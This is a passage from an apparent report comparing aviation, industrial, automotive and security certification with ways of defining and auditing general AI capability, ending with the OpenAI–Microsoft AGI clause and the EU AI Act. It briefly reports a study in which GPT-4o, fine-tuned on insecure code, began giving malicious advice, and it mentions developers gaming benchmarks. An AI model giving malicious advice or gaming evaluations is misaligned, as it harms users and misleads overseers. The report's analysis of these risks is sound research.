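Suppose the pusher acts only if the aircraft is in flight and the left sensor shows a steep angle and the right sensor does too. One test in which it pushes could satisfy the rule for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which it does not push. Level A needs at least four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three in which a different condition is the only false one. If a programmer typed "or" in place of the second "and", both Level B tests could still pass if all three conditions were true in one and false in the other, but the Level A tests would reveal the mistake.

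Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may show that a test is missing, or that the programmer added something the requirements don't call for. *DO-178C Guidance*, published by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, explains that developers also review the plans and designs, and use analysis where tests would be inconclusive or too expensive.

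The FAA expects a manufacturer to satisfy every objective for the level, so excellent testing can't make up for a missing review. This rule works better here than it would for ten noisy ability scores, because most objectives concern whether someone did a piece of work and left evidence of it.

When a manufacturer modifies approved software, the FAA expects it to analyse the effects of the change and decide what to verify again. Reusing unmodified software requires reviewing its history on other aircraft and planning how to fix any known safety problems. A manufacturer may sometimes keep using the older version of the standard under which it won approval, but then it may not claim to satisfy DO-178C. Software that a mechanic can load into an aircraft needs a part number that someone can check after loading, to confirm that the installed version is the approved one.

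### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

Factories, chemical plants and railways use a more general standard, IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers safety functions that electrical or computer systems perform. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The hazard analysis determines what the valve must do, and the risk assessment determines how reliably it must do it.

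Engineers express the required reliability of a safety function as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Suppose that without one, accidents would kill one person every 10 years on average. A function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would cut this to one death every 800 years, which corresponds to SIL 1. If society tolerates only one death every 5,000 years, the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which requires SIL 2.

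| Level | Reduction in risk | Failures per demand, if the function rarely acts | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts often or continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

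Pilz's *IEC 62061* gives the same hourly bands for the first three levels in the related machinery standard. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use, however good the design.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, not a whole product. A factory welding robot might have a SIL 3 emergency stop and a SIL 1 speed limit, and neither level measures how well the robot welds.

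Safety engineering involves more than component failure rates, though the bands could suggest otherwise. According to IEC, it was largely about those rates in the 1970s, but complex systems brought more systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, the software, maintenance or later modifications. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The main cause was the specification in 44% of them, changes after the system entered service in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small, but its largest category is specification errors, which ordinary testing handles badly. If the specification gives the wrong pressure for opening the valve, a valve that opens at that pressure will pass its test.

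IEC publishes the standard but leaves certification to independent bodies, according to its draft of the third edition (2025). The second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition has more detailed rules on staff competence and on how independent the checkers must be. It also clarifies how artificial intelligence fits into its scope, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis.

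### How much testing a failure rate requires

Suppose a function has not failed in n independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is about 3/p. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, they need 473 in total.

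Such testing is often practical for a function that rarely acts. Demonstrating the highest failure rate allowed takes 29 trials without a failure at SIL 1, 299 at SIL 2, about 3,000 at SIL 3 and about 30,000 at SIL 4. A company could simulate 30,000 pressure surges, but the result would only be as good as the simulated surges' resemblance to real ones.

Flight testing cannot practically show that an aircraft meets the limit for catastrophic failures, which is one per billion flight hours. The test would require about 3 billion hours without such a failure. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, it would take 1,000 years.

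Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected some apparent shortcuts, such as fitting a statistical model to the falling number of errors found during development and projecting it forward. Confirming such a small projected failure rate would again take far too much testing.

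Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of one version's failures also affect the other, both fail about once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that establishing independence would take as much testing as the method was supposed to avoid.

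Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet has a death rate no higher than that, its cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing roughly 96 deaths. Injuries are more common, so showing that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury. But a car could avoid minor collisions well and still have a rare fault that kills people.

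These calculations also assume that the system doesn't change during the test. A developer that updates its driving software every month can't simply add up the miles from each version, since an update may introduce a new error.

Certification therefore relies on the design and the development process as well as tests. Design evidence can be very strong. A cut-off switch that physically disconnects the pusher's motor works whatever is wrong with the software, and an engineer can check this from the wiring. Process evidence is weaker. It shows that competent people looked thoroughly for errors, but no accepted formula converts 71 completed objectives into a failure rate. The best argument for it is that coding errors have rarely caused airliner crashes. Trained pilots and backup systems must also have helped prevent such crashes, and the accident record does not show how much.

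### Operational design domains and safety cases

Engineers can't list every kind of situation a self-driving car will meet, but they can make the problem more manageable by limiting where and when the car drives itself. *J3016*, a set of definitions from the engineering association SAE International, calls these limits the operational design domain. ANSI (2018), in a summary since updated for the 2021 edition, describes it as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system or feature is designed to function. A robotaxi's domain might be certain streets in Phoenix, at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, without snow.

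SAE's scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A Level 4 car also drives without human help, but only in the conditions it was designed for. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes avoiding crashes part of the system's job from Level 3 upwards. The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the car, and the manufacturer assigns them according to what it designed the car to do, so a car that drives badly can still be Level 4. The 2021 edition is the latest, and the equivalent international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

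A stated domain makes test results easier to interpret, since miles on dry suburban roads are poor evidence of how a car drives in snow. It also means testing whether the car notices when it is about to leave the domain and stops safely.

Standards for aircraft software list objectives that every manufacturer has to meet. For self-driving cars, UL 4600 relies on a safety case instead. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The third edition, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks.

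The robotaxi company might start by claiming that its cars are acceptably safe on the chosen streets. It would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night, that it can stop safely after losing a camera, and that it recognises snow. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as track tests, fault simulations or records from the road. An assessor then looks for hazards the company overlooked and for evidence that doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

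This lets a company use new technology that no list of objectives covers, but two good assessors may disagree about whether the argument is convincing. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add to its lists of things to consider.

People who write a safety case also tend to look for reasons the product is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades.

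### Common Criteria and requirements written by buyers

Aircraft and car makers write many of the detailed requirements for their own products. In Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, buyers can write the requirements. Its 2022 edition is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408.

A group of users, often led by a government, writes a protection profile for a type of product, such as firewalls or the chips in passports. The profile lists the threats, the assumed conditions of use and the security requirements. A developer then writes a security target, which describes its product and names the profile it claims to meet. A licensed laboratory checks the documents, tests the product and tries to break into it. A national authority reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The certificate covers one version of the product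 in the configuration the laboratory tested.

The scheme also has seven evaluation assurance levels, which buyers easily misread. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, although Microsoft was regularly fixing serious security holes in it. The protection profile assumed a well-managed group of users with no hostile intentions. The certificate was accurate under that assumption, but it gave little assurance to someone who connected the computer to the internet.

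The developer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. The national authority's review and the laboratory's risk of losing its licence are meant to counter this.

### How regulators license pilots

Regulators license pilots mainly on experience and a sample of their performance, because nobody can inspect a pilot's design or trace a decision to a line of code.

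In the United States, a candidate for an airline pilot's licence usually needs 1,500 hours of flight experience and has to pass a theory exam. An FAA inspector or an authorised examiner then questions her and watches her fly, in an aircraft or a simulator. The standards are public and precise. In a steep turn, for example, she has to stay within 100 feet of her starting altitude and 10 knots of her starting speed. She has to pass every task, but she can retake the ones she failed.

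A licence alone does not allow a pilot to fly every airliner. She needs a type rating for each type of large aircraft or jet, and each rating requires its own training and test. Airline captains also return for a check or simulator training about every six months, and doctors examine them regularly.

A pilot's flight test is a very small sample by the calculation used for machines. If a candidate flies three good landing approaches out of three, the examiner can conclude with 95% confidence only that her failure rate is below 63%. Licensing works because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who has flown for 1,500 hours, can discuss the weather sensibly and lands well in a crosswind is very unlikely to lack a basic flying skill. A second pilot can also catch many of the remaining mistakes.

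### What the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX missed

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres, the engines made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one angle sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

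MCAS did what its requirements specified, so even perfect tests of those requirements would not have prevented the crashes. The mistake was in the hazard analysis, where Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the failed sensor. The real crews also faced a shaking control column and warnings about their speed and altitude, which made it much harder to work out what was happening.

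The classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the fail-safe rule would have forbidden that design.

Boeing also changed the function during development. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. This change should have led to a thorough new hazard analysis, but Boeing kept its assumption about the pilots.

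The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve much of the certification work on its behalf, and it had delegated a large part of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

Pilot training offered another chance to catch the problem, but the MAX shared a type rating with earlier 737s. The FAA required no simulator training for pilots who switched, and agreed to leave MCAS out of their manual. According to a 2020 report by a US House committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

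The FAA has good reasons to delegate checks to manufacturers. They employ far more specialists than it could, and doing every routine check itself would leave it less time for difficult questions. But the regulator has to understand a new function before it can decide which checks to delegate. With MCAS, someone outside the company needed to judge which failure class applied.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots must train in a simulator. A month later, Congress tightened the rules on delegation and told the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly how their systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond. The FAA did so in its 2024 guidance, which replaced a version from 1988.

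## What certification methods offer a definition of general capability

Every step in certifying the stick pusher followed from a statement of what the pusher is for. A general-purpose AI model has no such statement because its developer can't list in advance everything customers may use it for, such as drafting contracts, repairing payroll software or asking about a rash.

### The bounded-function objection

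Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, considers this gap a serious obstacle. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, she argues that most auditors examine an AI system's general properties without specifying the conditions in which it will operate. For general models this makes the risk "intractable", because each application brings its own hazards. Aviation regulators approve specific aircraft designs against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

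Khlaaf would extend the operational design domain from self-driving cars to AI in general. The developer would describe the application, the people involved, where harm could arise, the protected groups it could affect and the assets at stake. Each intended use would need its own risk assessment. Khlaaf's starting list has 17 areas of application and nine roles for a supervising person, which already makes 153 combinations.

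Much of the usual engineering evidence would be missing even for a single use. Engineers can't deduce a machine-learning model's behaviour from its design, as they often can with a conventional program, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. Test coverage measures also lose their meaning, because a neural network runs much the same code for every input. A single test might run every statement, as DO-178C requires at Level C, and reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour.

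Khlaaf also separates requirements from safety. A requirement describes what a system should do, whereas safety means avoiding harm, including harm from a system that does exactly what its makers intended. A definition of general capability is a requirement in this sense. The 737 MAX's MCAS software met its requirements and still contributed to two fatal crashes, so a capability certificate would not show that a system is safe.

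In 2025, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued more broadly that AI companies had adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering but replaced its methods with weaker ones, and that this lowers the standard for dangerous technology. A "certified AGI" would deserve the same criticism if the certificate were based only on benchmark scores.

### Listing the domains in advance

One reply is that a definition of general capability can cover a list of domains and conditions set in advance, rather than every conceivable task, and the developer can claim nothing beyond that list. For example, the definition might cover text and image tasks in English, in 20 named fields, that take a skilled person up to eight hours and that the AI must complete without human help after the first instruction.

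An auditor can test a claim like that. Trail of Bits took a compatible position in comments to the NTIA, an American agency that advises the government on telecommunications policy. When the agency asked whether accountability practices could work without legal standards, the company replied that they could work only insofar as they assess "already specified claims, to which developers can be held accountable".

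Khlaaf's objection is also stronger against safety claims than against capability claims. To certify safety, an assessor has to look for rare, severe failures, and every new use may add some. An auditor certifying capability needs a representative sample of tasks from each field, and an occasional failure lowers the score but doesn't refute the claim.

The drawback of this reply is that "general" no longer has its everyday meaning. A customer who works in a field outside the twenty listed gets no assurance from the certificate. That seems acceptable if the list of fields always appears next to the label, but misleading if the developer advertises the label alone.

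Describing the conditions precisely enough is harder than listing the fields. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls the operational design domain a key part of a developer's argument, but notes that European regulators give no guidelines on tools and methods for meeting their objectives. For a camera system that recognises runways, engineers can at least use measurable quantities such as distance, angle and brightness. Five quantities with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, and a simulator could test them all.

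Language tasks have no agreed equivalent. The closest candidate is probably the set of 18 demand scales by Zhou and colleagues. Each scale has six levels, which makes about 100 trillion combinations, but their battery has only 16,108 questions. Limiting the claim to tasks rated 3 or lower on every scale would still leave about 69 billion combinations. An auditor therefore has to either assume that success changes fairly smoothly between the combinations in the battery or settle for an average success rate over a stated mix of tasks.

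### Machine learning in certified aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already have to deal with machine learning, and so far they have kept its functions narrow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists uses such as spotting other aircraft, detecting debris on a runway and helping mechanics with visual inspections.

The second issue of EASA's guidance, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. For supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, EASA said it would initially accept no components at software levels A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. It limited unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D. It left reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, for later. Developers of leading language models rely heavily on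 reinforcement learning, so the guidance largely did not cover those models.

Binding rules are still being developed. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, lists what the proposal excludes: systems that could fail catastrophically, systems that keep learning in service, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools without independent human checks. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

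In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge), and operations with no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, EASA limits the guidance to narrow AI and writes that AGI "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". But the draft allows ready-made language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. A general model could therefore qualify for a narrow job without anyone certifying its generality.

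Manufacturers also need an agreed way to comply, as DO-178C provides for conventional software. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing one together, ED-324/ARP6983. They planned to limit the first edition to models that engineers train in advance and then freeze, excluding those that keep learning in flight. EASA said in March 2024 that the standard was still in development, and its September overview of its AI activities (EASA, 2026) mentions no finished version.

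A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe writes vehicle regulations for much of the world outside the United States. Its Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane and their distance without the driver's attention. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h on motorway-type roads, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on a wider regulation for automated driving, which on the usual timetable would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest.

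Regulation 157 sets requirements for how the car behaves and does not exclude any learning method by name. But approval applies to a vehicle type, and a car that kept learning on the road would soon differ from the type the authorities had approved. Aviation bans learning in service for the same practical reason.

### Why a pilot's licence is a poor model

A pilot's licence is a risky precedent for certifying the general capability of a language model. The licence rests on a small sample of manoeuvres, which is informative only because human skills tend to go together, and a language model's skills may not.

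In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A person who has learned the cipher can decode both, perhaps a little more slowly when the sequence is unlikely. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did much better but still showed traces of the same pattern.

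In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations of a model's performance on one question after seeing it answer another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on questions they got wrong.

These results come from old models, and the gaps may have narrowed since. On the other hand, the demand scales predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the text of the questions did. Success on one task is therefore some evidence of success on similar tasks, but an auditor has to measure which tasks are similar for a machine.

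An auditor can avoid part of the problem by drawing tasks at random from a listed domain, instead of using a fixed list as a flight examiner does. The average score then estimates the system's success across that domain, however uneven its abilities are. The auditor needs a theory of how skills generalise only when somebody applies the result outside the domain.

A high average can still hide complete failure in one field. Suppose a definition covers 20 fields equally, and a system succeeds at 95% of tasks in 19 of them and at none in the last, for an overall success rate of about 90%. With 400 tasks, the auditor would see about 20 failures and no successes in that field, which is hard to miss, but only if the report gives separate results for each field. A weakness that affects 1% of the tasks in every field would probably go unnoticed.

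A second pilot is also a better safeguard than a second copy of a model, because every copy has the same blind spots.

The pilot's licence is also less general than the analogy assumes, since pilots need separate type ratings, which come close to the assessment of each use that Khlaaf demands. The nearest equivalent to a pilot's required flight hours would be a trial in which a system does the work alongside people but nobody acts on its output. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft allows such "shadow operations" to collect data. A few months of shadow work in each listed field would be stronger evidence for a claim of general capability than another exam.

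### Showing that a system cannot do something

Certification helps a manufacturer show that its product works well enough. It is much less useful to a developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold, because that developer has to show that its system can't do something.

Suppose a safety duty applies to any system that can run a software project for a week without help. To show that a system can't do this, testers have to rule out that it could with better instructions, better tools or further training. If each serious attempt to elicit the ability had an independent 2% chance of revealing it, 50 attempts would all fail 36% of the time. The testers would need 149 failures to reach 95% confidence. Real attempts are not independent, because the same team will keep trying similar ideas, so even 149 failures may be weak evidence.

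Engineers can sometimes prove from a machine's design that it can't do something, as with the switch that disconnects the stick pusher's motor. AI developers can do the same for a deployed product, for example by giving it no network connection so that it can't send email. But this evidence applies only to that installation, and it no longer holds if someone later connects the same model to a network.

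Safety cases are more promising because they allow different kinds of argument. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer identifies ways an attacker could cause harm, chooses test tasks that represent the necessary steps, and argues that a model that fails them could not help an attacker much. The template lets critics see where the argument may be weak, such as in the choice of tasks or the testers' effort, but it does not make the model's failures stronger evidence.

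Aircraft engineers also use margins when they can't calculate something exactly. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service. A capability threshold could include a margin too. If the duty begins with 40-hour tasks, the developer might have to show that its system fails reliably at 10-hour tasks, even after an independent team has tried to improve its performance. Nobody knows the right margin for AI, and some harmless systems would fall under the duty, but when the danger is serious, that is better than missing a dangerous system.

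Another engineering technique is to pair a complicated component with a simple, well-understood monitor that can shut it down. This can support a claim that the whole system is safe even if nobody fully understands the component. It doesn't support a claim that the system is capable, because the monitor can't supply a good answer when it blocks a bad one.

### Tools that carry over

Certification's record-keeping and checking practices transfer to definitions of general capability much better than its failure rates do. These practices apply to the test and the claim, so they work even when nobody can explain how the model reaches its answers.

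**Configuration control** means recording the exact version tested and preventing unrecorded changes. EASA lists it as part of AI assurance. UN Regulation 156, on software updates for vehicles, requires car makers to track the software relevant to each approval. For an AI system, the record would need a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, along with the harness and every other test setting. A company that hosts its own model can change any of these, and customers may not notice. The auditor should therefore be able to confirm the fingerprint on the company's servers.

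**Traceability** is lost inside the model, because no line of code corresponds to a particular answer. According to the blog post on EASA's draft, the agency uses the operational design domain as a substitute, so engineers show that an output occurred within the declared conditions. But people write a definition of capability and its tests, so an auditor can still link every clause to the tasks that test it, every task to the recorded runs and every run to the verdict. If someone finds 30 faulty tasks, the auditor can remove them and recalculate the result the same day.

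**Independent laboratories** can rerun the tests and look for ways the developer has favoured its own system, but what they can check depends on their access. A laboratory that can only send questions to a public website could check a score but not a claim about the training data. EASA suggests that authorities work out early what expertise, documents and test evidence they need, and which parts they can review themselves.

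Under EASA's rule for tools, including AI tools, a tool may not need its own proof of reliability if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval to a level that matches the risk. This applies to benchmarks that use a language model to grade answers. Suppose the grading model accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. A system that gets 78% of the tasks right would score about 80.2%, enough to clear a pass mark of 80%. The auditor should first test the grader on answers that people have already marked.

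**Re-testing after change** is necessary for AI systems and requires more testing than it does for conventional software. An aircraft manufacturer can often show that a change to the cabin lighting does not affect the flight controls, and repeat only the affected tests. Models can't be separated into parts in this way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. A small update could change any of the listed abilities, so the safe default is to repeat the whole battery with new tasks. For frequent minor updates, an auditor might run a random quarter of the battery and require the rest only if the results shift, though a quarter of the tasks will miss small declines.

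EASA wants authorities to ask how operators will detect falling performance, changes in the incoming data and misuse once a system is in service. A developer with a capability certificate could likewise report how often its system fails on real work in the listed fields. A large gap between those failure rates and the test results would be a reason to reconsider the verdict.

A good definition would combine methods from all three traditions, taking tasks from benchmarks, norms and a comparison group from human test batteries, and rules about versions, independence and limits on use from certification.

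| | Benchmark batteries | Human cognitive batteries | Certification standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What their authors define | A set of tasks and a scoring rule | Abilities, and a person's standing in a norming sample | A function, its operating conditions and the failures that are tolerable |
| What counts as evidence | Scores from one system in a particular harness | Scores under standard administration, with norms, reliability figures and validity studies | Design analysis, process records, tests and sometimes service history |
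| Who checks | Often the developer or the benchmark's makers | A trained examiner gives the test; outside researchers study its quality | Independent reviewers and a regulator, laboratory or assessor |
| How they handle change | New versions replace saturated or faulty ones, and old scores may not be comparable | The publisher issues new editions with new norms | The manufacturer analyses each change, repeats the affected work and may need new approval |
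| What a pass licenses | A statement about performance on those tasks | Conclusions about people like those in the norming sample; for machines, only with evidence that the test measures the same ability | Sale or use of the approved version, within the stated conditions |

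## Capability definitions that already bind developers

Contracts, laws and company policies already make money or duties depend on defined capabilities. Most of these definitions lack the norms, error rates and version records that a thorough audit would need. The best-known example was the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which tied commercial rights to AGI for almost seven years.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

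When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Microsoft could sell these technologies but had no claim to AGI itself. The only public definition of AGI was the sentence in OpenAI's Charter, and OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had been reached, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. An auditor could have confirmed that the board had voted, but could not have confirmed that its decision was correct.

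According to a report by The Information that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. WIRED later reported that Microsoft had to approve any claim to have met this test.

Profit is much easier to audit than intelligence, because accountants have rules for it. But the reported wording depends on whether the systems can generate the money, so an auditor would have to forecast their profits. A system that earns $5 billion a year would qualify if the forecast covered twenty years, but not if it covered ten. Profit also depends on prices, competition and the cost of chips. A narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements could pass, while a system that could do every office job might fail if OpenAI gave it away.

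In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI it made. It published neither the criteria nor the panel members' names, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed companies awarding themselves AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He and Sam Altman still had no shared definition when they discussed the companies' deal in a joint podcast, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

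The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself. But the announced process began only when OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement described no other way for Microsoft or anyone else to put the question to the panel. If the companies had disclosed whether the panel met and who sat on it, an outsider could have checked those facts, but couldn't have repeated the panel's reasoning without the criteria.

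In February 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. It is unclear whether that definition was still the $100 billion test, and because it was unpublished, outsiders could not confirm that it hadn't changed.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical summaries of new terms, which do not mention AGI. The table compares the new terms with the October terms that depended on AGI.

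| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Until AGI | The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
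| Limits on the computing power Microsoft may use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the new wording to mean that the AGI clause was dead. They are clearly right about payments and exclusivity. It is unclear from the summaries what happened to the research rights or the limits on computing power. Greg Brockman said in September that no contract depended on AGI anymore, which suggests that those conditions are gone too, though he is not a neutral source.

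An accountant can audit the new payment terms using the contract and the books, without testing a model. The two companies had billions of dollars at stake and replaced a capability condition with a date and a cap. Other motives surely mattered, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, but the change is some evidence that AGI was a poor contractual trigger.

### Generality in the EU AI Act

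The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates "general-purpose AI models" rather than AGI. It defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition specifies no tasks or comparison group, so an auditor could not apply it without further criteria.

A recital, which helps people interpret the law, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters counts if its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision, such as predicting the next word. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a different rule of thumb, which is that a model counts if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech would not count,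 because it does one narrow job.

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

When a definition compares a model with other models, the best model qualifies regardless of what it can do. A weaker model might also stop qualifying without changing. Suppose a model matches the leaders in 2025 and its developer keeps selling it. By 2027, it may be far behind newer models and no longer qualify, even though it can help a criminal as much as before.

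The Act partly solves this by presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer.

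The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute, or an estimate based on cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
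- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure capability directly. An auditor could check most of the other figures, but the Annex gives no weights or pass marks for capability, so two officials with the same figures could reach different decisions. That flexibility helps the Commission catch an unusual model, but it gives developers less warning of where the threshold is.

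### Why compute is easy to audit

An auditor can estimate training compute in two ways that should agree. The first uses the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

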